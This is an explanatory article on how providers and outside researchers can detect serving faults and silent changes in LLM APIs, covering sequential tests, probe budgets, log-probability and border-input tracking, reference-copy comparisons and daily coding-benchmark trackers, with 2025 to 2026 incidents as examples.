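Sequential tests allow for this continual checking. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score that changes with every result:

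$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no fault})}\right)$$

Suppose a detector wrongly flags one healthy answer in 1,000, and a fault would raise the share of answers flagged to nine in 1,000. Each flagged answer adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the score, and each clean answer subtracts about 0.008. The score never falls below zero, so months of good results can't delay the response to a new fault.

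If the alert threshold is set at 15, the theory guarantees an average of at least e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) probes between false alarms, which takes a year at 373 probes an hour. The fault would trigger the alert after about 1,270 probes on average, or roughly three and a half hours. This assumes that probe results are independent, so a temporary problem that spoils many probes at once could still cause a false alarm.

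After an alert, the system could reverse the latest deployment automatically or call an engineer. Automatic rollback makes sense when the evidence is hard to explain any other way, such as when short prompts start arriving at long-context servers just after a routing change. An engineer should investigate a small drop in task scores before any rollback, because the latest deployment may not have caused it. The probes should keep running after a rollback because it may not remove the underlying fault. For example, reversing the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 would have lowered the share of requests affected but left the original routing fault in place.

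An early alert also shortens the list of possible causes. An alert on 5 August 2025 would have pointed engineers to changes made that day, before the late-August deployments added more possible causes.

### What these checks would have caught in 2025

The estimates below again assume 373 probes an hour to each affected model. Anthropic has not published the shares affected by the corruption and top-k faults, so the times for those faults are much less certain.

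| Fault | Check most likely to catch it | Likely time to detection | Actual time to the first fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Record of which server pool answered | About an hour on Anthropic's own platform | 30 days |
| Corruption | Detector of unexpected characters | About 8 hours if one answer in 1,000 contained one | 3 to 8 days |
| Top-k | Comparison of chosen tokens with those that top-p permits | Perhaps within a day | 9 to 18 days |

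Task scores alone would have been a poor way to find the routing fault in early August. The earlier calculation called for 980,000 scored requests in each group, which would take about 110 days to collect at 373 an hour. But even without a good measure of quality, Anthropic could have found the fault on the first day, more than three weeks before the affected share rose sharply, by checking where its probes had been routed.

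A detector that examined live answers would have caught the corruption fault even faster. A hypothetical service that handles 10 million requests a day and corrupts one answer in 1,000 would produce 10,000 corrupted answers a day, or about seven a minute. The reference comparison might also have caught the fault before a stray character appeared, by showing that an unsuitable token had received a high probability. Anthropic has not said whether it runs its new test for unexpected characters on production traffic as well as before deployment.

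The top-k fault is the hardest to estimate because it depended on batch size and model configuration. Probes on production servers would at least have shared batches with users' requests, so over a day they would have run at many of the batch sizes that occurred in practice. Probing every model directly would also have tested Opus 3 from the start, without waiting for user reports.

The top-k fault was sensitive to debugging tools, so recording every token's probability on the production server might have hidden it. A reference machine avoids this problem because it can check whether a chosen token was permissible using only the prompt, the output text and the sampling settings.

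These times also benefit from hindsight, since Anthropic would have had to build the checks before it knew which faults were coming.

### Heavy load and long sessions

Short probes can add little traffic. Sending 373 an hour to each of five models, plus 1,200 direct probes an hour, makes about 74,000 a day, or 0.7% of the traffic on a service with 10 million daily requests. But a probe that gives a model a large programming task could use as much computation as hundreds of short questions, so the provider would probably have to run such probes less often and detect faults more slowly.

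A fixed set of probes also covers only a small part of what users do. They send images, connect unusual tools and mix languages in one message. Commey notes that production monitoring can reveal failures that a prepared test set does not cover. Engineers could add probes based on complaints, using conversations that users had agreed to share, but they could add each one only after a fault had already affected someone.

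Faults that depend on load may take longer to find than the earlier table suggests. At the rate of bad outputs in Z.ai's simulation, a provider needs 7,488 probes for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the fault appeared only in the busiest two hours of the day, sending that many probes during those hours would take ten days. Sending more probes at busy times would help, but would use computing capacity when the provider has least to spare.

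Long sessions are harder to test. To catch the Claude Code caching bug of spring 2026, a probe could have started a programming task, waited 61 minutes and then continued for ten turns. It would have had to run through Claude Code, because the API was unaffected. Someone would also have had to think of testing an idle session, but the engineers writing code specifically for idle sessions had good reason to.

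### Soak periods and gradual rollouts

Slow checks do less harm if a change reaches users slowly. For this reason, Anthropic promised in April 2026 to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make its models less capable. During a soak period, engineers leave a change running for a set time before they expand it. They then extend it to more users in stages.

For example, suppose a provider rolls out a faulty version to 1% of traffic on the first day, 10% on the second, 50% on the third and 100% on the fourth. If engineers find the fault at the end of the second day, the faulty version has handled 0.11 days' worth of the service's requests. With an immediate full release, it would have handled two days' worth, about 18 times as many. The old version also remains in service during the rollout, so engineers can compare the two under the same traffic conditions.

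At the 1% stage, though, fewer than four of the 373 hourly probes would reach the new version. The provider would need to send extra probes directly to that version and keep it running long enough for slow problems to develop. A one-hour soak period, for instance, could not have revealed the caching bug.

Anthropic's policy also depends on engineers recognising which changes might reduce quality. They would have recognised the March 2026 cut in reasoning effort as one, because their own tests had shown a slight loss of quality. But they saw the caching change as an efficiency improvement and the August 2025 load-balancing change as routine, so they might not have applied the extra precautions to either.

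## Detecting changes from outside the provider

Customers and researchers can also send probes, but they see only the prompt, the answer, the response time and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. They can't see which server replied or what engineers recently changed, so they have to compare the service's answers with its own earlier ones, with those from a trusted copy of the same model, or with known solutions to a set of tasks.

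### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

Some services return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its most likely tokens) along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that an outsider can use them to detect a change even by sending the prompt "x" and asking for only one token.

The researchers send the prompt several times in each of two periods and average every token's log-probability within each period. Their test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages, where *n* is the number of different tokens seen:

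$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Services return log-probabilities for only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. When a token is missing, the researchers give it the lowest log-probability returned in that response, because its true value can't be higher. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in one period and −0.5, −1.4 and −2.9 in the next, *S* is 0.1.

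Rounding and batching make log-probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so *S* is rarely zero. To find out how large *S* gets by chance, the researchers pool the responses from both periods, then repeatedly shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate *S*. If very few shuffles produce a value as large as the original, the service has probably changed.

They tested the method on five small open-weight models and 58 altered versions of each, made by brief extra training, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to them. They compared it with two alternatives. One compares accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, and the other is the test of whole answers proposed in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). Accuracy in the table is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than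 an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking costs far less than the other methods. Its overall accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is less certain because the intervals overlap considerably, but it was clearly better at finding small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about 0.1% of the weights, whereas the algebra questions needed about 6% and Model Equality Testing needed half. However, every alteration in this benchmark changed the weights and affected every request, and the faults of August 2025 did neither, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method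 would have detected those faults.

The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to query 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They collected over 1.7 million responses from ten providers, not including Anthropic. They had no record of real changes to check against, so they set a strict alarm. It compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it, and went off only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely.

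The alarm flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Two of them appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so there may have been only 35 separate events. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37. The researchers found this striking because users might expect a model with public weights to be more stable.

Part of the explanation is that most of the endpoints served open-weight models. If all the models from OpenAI, xAI and Azure were closed, closed models had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 of the 42.8 combined years of observation, or about 0.27 a year per endpoint. Open-weight models had about 1.08, four times the rate, though much of the difference comes from OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints had no suspected changes.

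In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it regularly made changes. None confirmed or denied a particular change, so the study could show that the output had shifted but not why.

### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Log-probability tracking works only on endpoints that return log-probabilities. When the researchers tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% did. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It depends on finding "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token.

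The sampling formula explains why a tie is so useful. When only two tokens matter and the leading one has probability *p*, the researchers' measure of how easily a single answer can reveal a change reduces to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,\delta^2$$

where *T* is the temperature and δ is the amount by which the change shifts the gap between the two scores. If the tokens are tied, *p*(1−*p*) stays at 1/4 while *T*² shrinks, so the measure grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token leads, *p*(1−*p*) shrinks much faster than *T*², and the measure falls to zero.

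For example, at a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with equal scores each appear half the time. A change that raises one score by 0.05 makes that token appear 99.3% of the time. If the same token had already been ahead by a full point, it would have appeared practically every time before and after the change, and nobody could have noticed the change.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory. In practice, they are common enough because the numbers have limited precision and the batch varies. The method works as follows:

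1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that get more than one answer. Three tries reveal an even two-way tie 75% of the time.
2. Send five of these border inputs 50 times each, to record how often each answer normally appears.
3. At each later check, send the five prompts three times each and compare the answers with the record.

Three answers per prompt is a very small sample. A prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer all three times in one check out of four, so relying on a single prompt would raise frequent false alarms. All five prompts would do this in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks, so the researchers average the results.

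On nine small models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 for the same money, and reaching 0.88 cost $67. The researchers also found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. An input on the border for one provider's copy of a model was more likely to be on the border for another provider's copy, but this hardly helped to predict the border inputs of a different model.

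They then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes a year per endpoint, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, although the two studies used different alarms and the later one's sample was weighted toward cheap endpoints. One of the eight changes has a confirmed cause. On 29 January 2026, Together AI's public changelog recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Two other changes, on copies of DeepSeek-V3 at other hosts, may reflect a similar replacement.

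The method requires a temperature close to zero, so it cannot work as designed on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, which reject non-default temperatures. Many endpoints behaved differently at exactly zero than at temperatures just above it. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that providers handle zero as a special case. If so, these probes may test code that most users' requests never run.

### Comparing a host with a reference copy

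A service that has been faulty since launch won't show a change. An outsider needs a reference to compare it against to find the fault, and anyone with enough hardware can make one for an open-weight model.

Model Equality Testing uses this approach. Gao and colleagues collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the reference and from the commercial service. They measured the similarity *k* of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which the characters match, and estimated the distance between the two services as

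$$\overline{k}_{\text{within reference}} + \overline{k}_{\text{within service}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{between the two}}$$

If two services run the same model in the same way, their answers should resemble each other as much as answers from a single service do, and the distance between the two sets of answers should be close to zero. In simulations that compared tokens instead of characters, the test based on this distance had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization or watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written).

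In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. It flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's and several of Amazon Bedrock's. Some services differed from the reference about as much as an entirely different model would. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed that Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, and stated that no provider saw the results before publication.

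Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run a reference copy of their closed models, so the closest substitute is the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it to test "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One service's answers, sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, differed detectably from the official ones on competition mathematics and science questions. Finding no difference would have been weaker evidence. According to the paper, the test covers only the prompts it samples and can't certify that a service is faithful. The method also can't find faults in the official service, because it treats that service as correct.

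Model developers can provide the reference answers themselves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released K2 Vendor Verifier because Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check it, as the company explained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes “Kimi K2 Thinking”* (2025). According to the documentation for EvalScope's adaptation, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of conversations to the host and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model calls a tool, such as a search function, in the same cases, and whether the calls are correctly formatted.

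vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much such a test can reveal. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on the vLLM serving program and sent it the verifier's 4,000 requests. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 valid tool calls, but the vLLM version made only 218. The engineer traced the gap to three mistakes in the code around the model:

- vLLM left out a template setting that marks where the model's reply should begin.
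- It converted empty messages into a form that the template then printed as stray text.
- It discarded tool calls whose identifiers departed slightly from the expected format.

Repairs to the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid, partly because Moonshot's service has extra software that prevents the model from calling tools the user hasn't offered. The verifier therefore measures how closely a host matches Moonshot's whole product, so a host that runs the weights correctly can still score lower than Moonshot's own service.

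Moonshot expanded the test into six checks when it released Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”* describes the checks, which cover sampling settings, image input, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers. Moonshot chose the long mathematical answers partly to expose KV cache bugs. It says the differences between hosts and its own service are "widespread". Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when other hosts look unreliable, but the vLLM case shows that at least some of the problems are real. A full run takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, which is reasonable for approving a new host but too slow and expensive to repeat every hour.

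### Public trackers that rerun coding tasks

Some outsiders rerun the same kind of work every day, because most customers care more about whether the model still does its job than about its probabilities. Marginlab, which says it is independent of the model developers, built a tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs 50 programming tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark through Claude Code. Running them through Claude Code is sensible because it tests the program customers use, including its system prompt.

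The sample is far too small to detect most of the faults discussed so far. The first three columns of the table come from the account of Marginlab's tracker. The last column assumes, as in earlier examples, that a fault lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points on the tasks it affects.

| Period | Tasks run | Change needed for significance at the 5% level | Share of tasks the fault must affect |
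|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points | 69% |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points | 24% |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 12% |

These figures understate the drop needed for reliable detection, because a true drop of exactly the size shown would reach significance only about half the time. The daily figure also matches a calculation that treats the normal success rate as known exactly. If the baseline came from one other day of 50 tasks, the threshold would be nearly 20 points.

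However, the formula treats each result as if its task were drawn fresh from a large pool. If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, some will succeed almost every time and others almost never, so the daily score should vary less. The tracker could then use a lower threshold based on the observed variation.

Its maker acknowledged on Hacker News that the daily confidence intervals were "not super useful" and that weekly totals were more sensitive. He was running the tasks on a $200-a-month subscription and estimated that they would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices. In another Hacker News discussion, a commenter who identified himself as a co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at the same price per task. An earlier public effort, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because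 it cost $5 a day.

In the same discussion, in January 2026, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team wrote that the company had introduced a fault in the program on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th. This doesn't show that the tracker had detected the fault, because two days of results would cover 100 tasks, for which the threshold is about 10 points. The line in Claude Code's system prompt that caused a 3% drop in April 2026 was in place for four days, or 200 tasks, for which the threshold is about 7 points. A tracker of this size is better suited to detecting a change like the reduced reasoning effort of March 2026, which affected everyone who kept the default and lasted 34 days. Over that period's 1,700 tasks, it could have detected a loss of a little over two points.

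Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots each day's result with a 90% confidence interval. Even if the intervals were calculated perfectly and the service never changed, about nine or ten of the 95 would miss the true success rate, so some days can look bad by chance.

### What outside probes would have shown in August 2025

The routing fault initially sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. At that rate, a probe sent once an hour would have reached them about once every 125 hours, or four or five times between 5 and 29 August, so an outsider would probably have received some affected answers but would have struggled to recognise them.

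The alarm in the log-probability study would have missed the abnormal responses because it averages 24 responses. One abnormal response moves the average by only 1/24 of its own shift. To push *S* above 1.0, a single abnormal response would have to change the log-probabilities by 24 on average, making typical tokens more than ten billion times more or less likely. At the peak share of 16%, about four responses in 24 would have been abnormal, and each would still have needed an average shift of about 6, which changes a token's likelihood by a factor of more than 400.

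Border inputs would have done no better. With 16% of requests reaching faulty servers, even if those servers always chose the same one of two tied tokens, that token's share of the answers would have risen only from 50% to 58%. Fifteen answers a day are too few to detect that shift. A daily coding tracker would also have missed the fault in early August, because at 50 tasks a day it would need more than 53 years to collect the 980,000 scored requests per group estimated earlier.

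An outsider could detect changes better by looking at each response separately instead of averaging them, because an abnormal set of log-probabilities might stand out on its own. Sending 373 one-token requests an hour would cost about $53 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But Anthropic uses three types of chip, so normal responses might already fall into several groups, and a new group could come from a new type of server rather than a fault.

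The prompt might also have been too short to trigger the fault. One reader guessed that the long-context servers saved memory by compressing their record of earlier text. If so, the letter "x" would have given them almost nothing to compress, and the wrong server could have returned a normal answer.

Short answers are especially unlikely to reveal the corruption fault. In the earlier invented example, one token in 20,000 was corrupt. A monitor that requested one token an hour would receive a corrupt one about once in 2.3 years, whereas a 1,000-token answer would contain at least one about 5% of the time. The B3IT study also counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and the fault on the two Opus models was shorter than that.

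The top-k fault might not have shown in the log-probabilities, so an outsider would have had to detect it from the text. A border input would have been a poor test because both of its usual answers are acceptable. A prompt with one overwhelmingly likely answer would have been much better, provided it landed in a batch of the right size.

### From a detected change to a drop in quality

A detected change may be harmless. When Kübler and colleagues moved a model to an older type of GPU, hundreds of its answers changed but its accuracy did not fall. A sensitive detector could still raise an alarm. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study was probably trivial too. The returned tokens looked different but had the same probabilities, which suggests a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text.

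To measure the connection between change and quality, Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of services with the difference in their accuracy on HumanEval's programming problems. The correlation was moderate, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). In some pairs, both services did very badly but in different ways, so the distance was large even though their accuracy was almost equal.

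Checking only the first token can also miss a drop in quality. For example, a provider could make its model stop earlier when the service is busy, which might make long answers worse without affecting the first token. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think such changes are rare. That may be true of changes to the model itself, but it is less convincing for serving faults, several of which appeared only in long answers or long sessions.

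The B3IT study recommends using its method as a cheap first step that prompts a more thorough investigation. After an alarm, an outsider could run a few thousand benchmark questions and use the paired test described earlier to check whether quality had fallen on them, but only if someone had saved answers from before the change. Finding the cause usually takes the provider's help. The study's one confirmed cause came from a changelog, which takes a provider very little effort to publish.

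### Probes that a provider can recognise

A request for one token in reply to the letter "x" doesn't look like ordinary use, so a provider could recognise it and send it to a healthy server, or store the old log-probabilities and return them after a change. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be unwise because getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Their study contains no evidence that any provider did this.

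A provider can also hinder the method without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This made each probe on OpenRouter more expensive. The researchers give no reason for the rule, which may have had nothing to do with monitoring.

Public benchmarks have the same weakness. Commenters on Hacker News worried that Anthropic could identify the tracker's tasks and give them special treatment, and one compared this to graphics-card makers who had tuned their software to recognise well-known tests. This was speculation, but an outsider can't rule it out from the scores.

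The best defence is to make probes resemble ordinary requests. An outsider can use several accounts, vary the timing and keep the tasks private. Border inputs help a little because they differ from model to model, so a provider has no standard list to check. However, they are still very short requests with very short answers, which may make them recognisable. Longer, more natural prompts are harder to recognise and more likely to trigger a fault that depends on the input. They also cost more, so a small outside group paying for every token may be able to send only a few each day.
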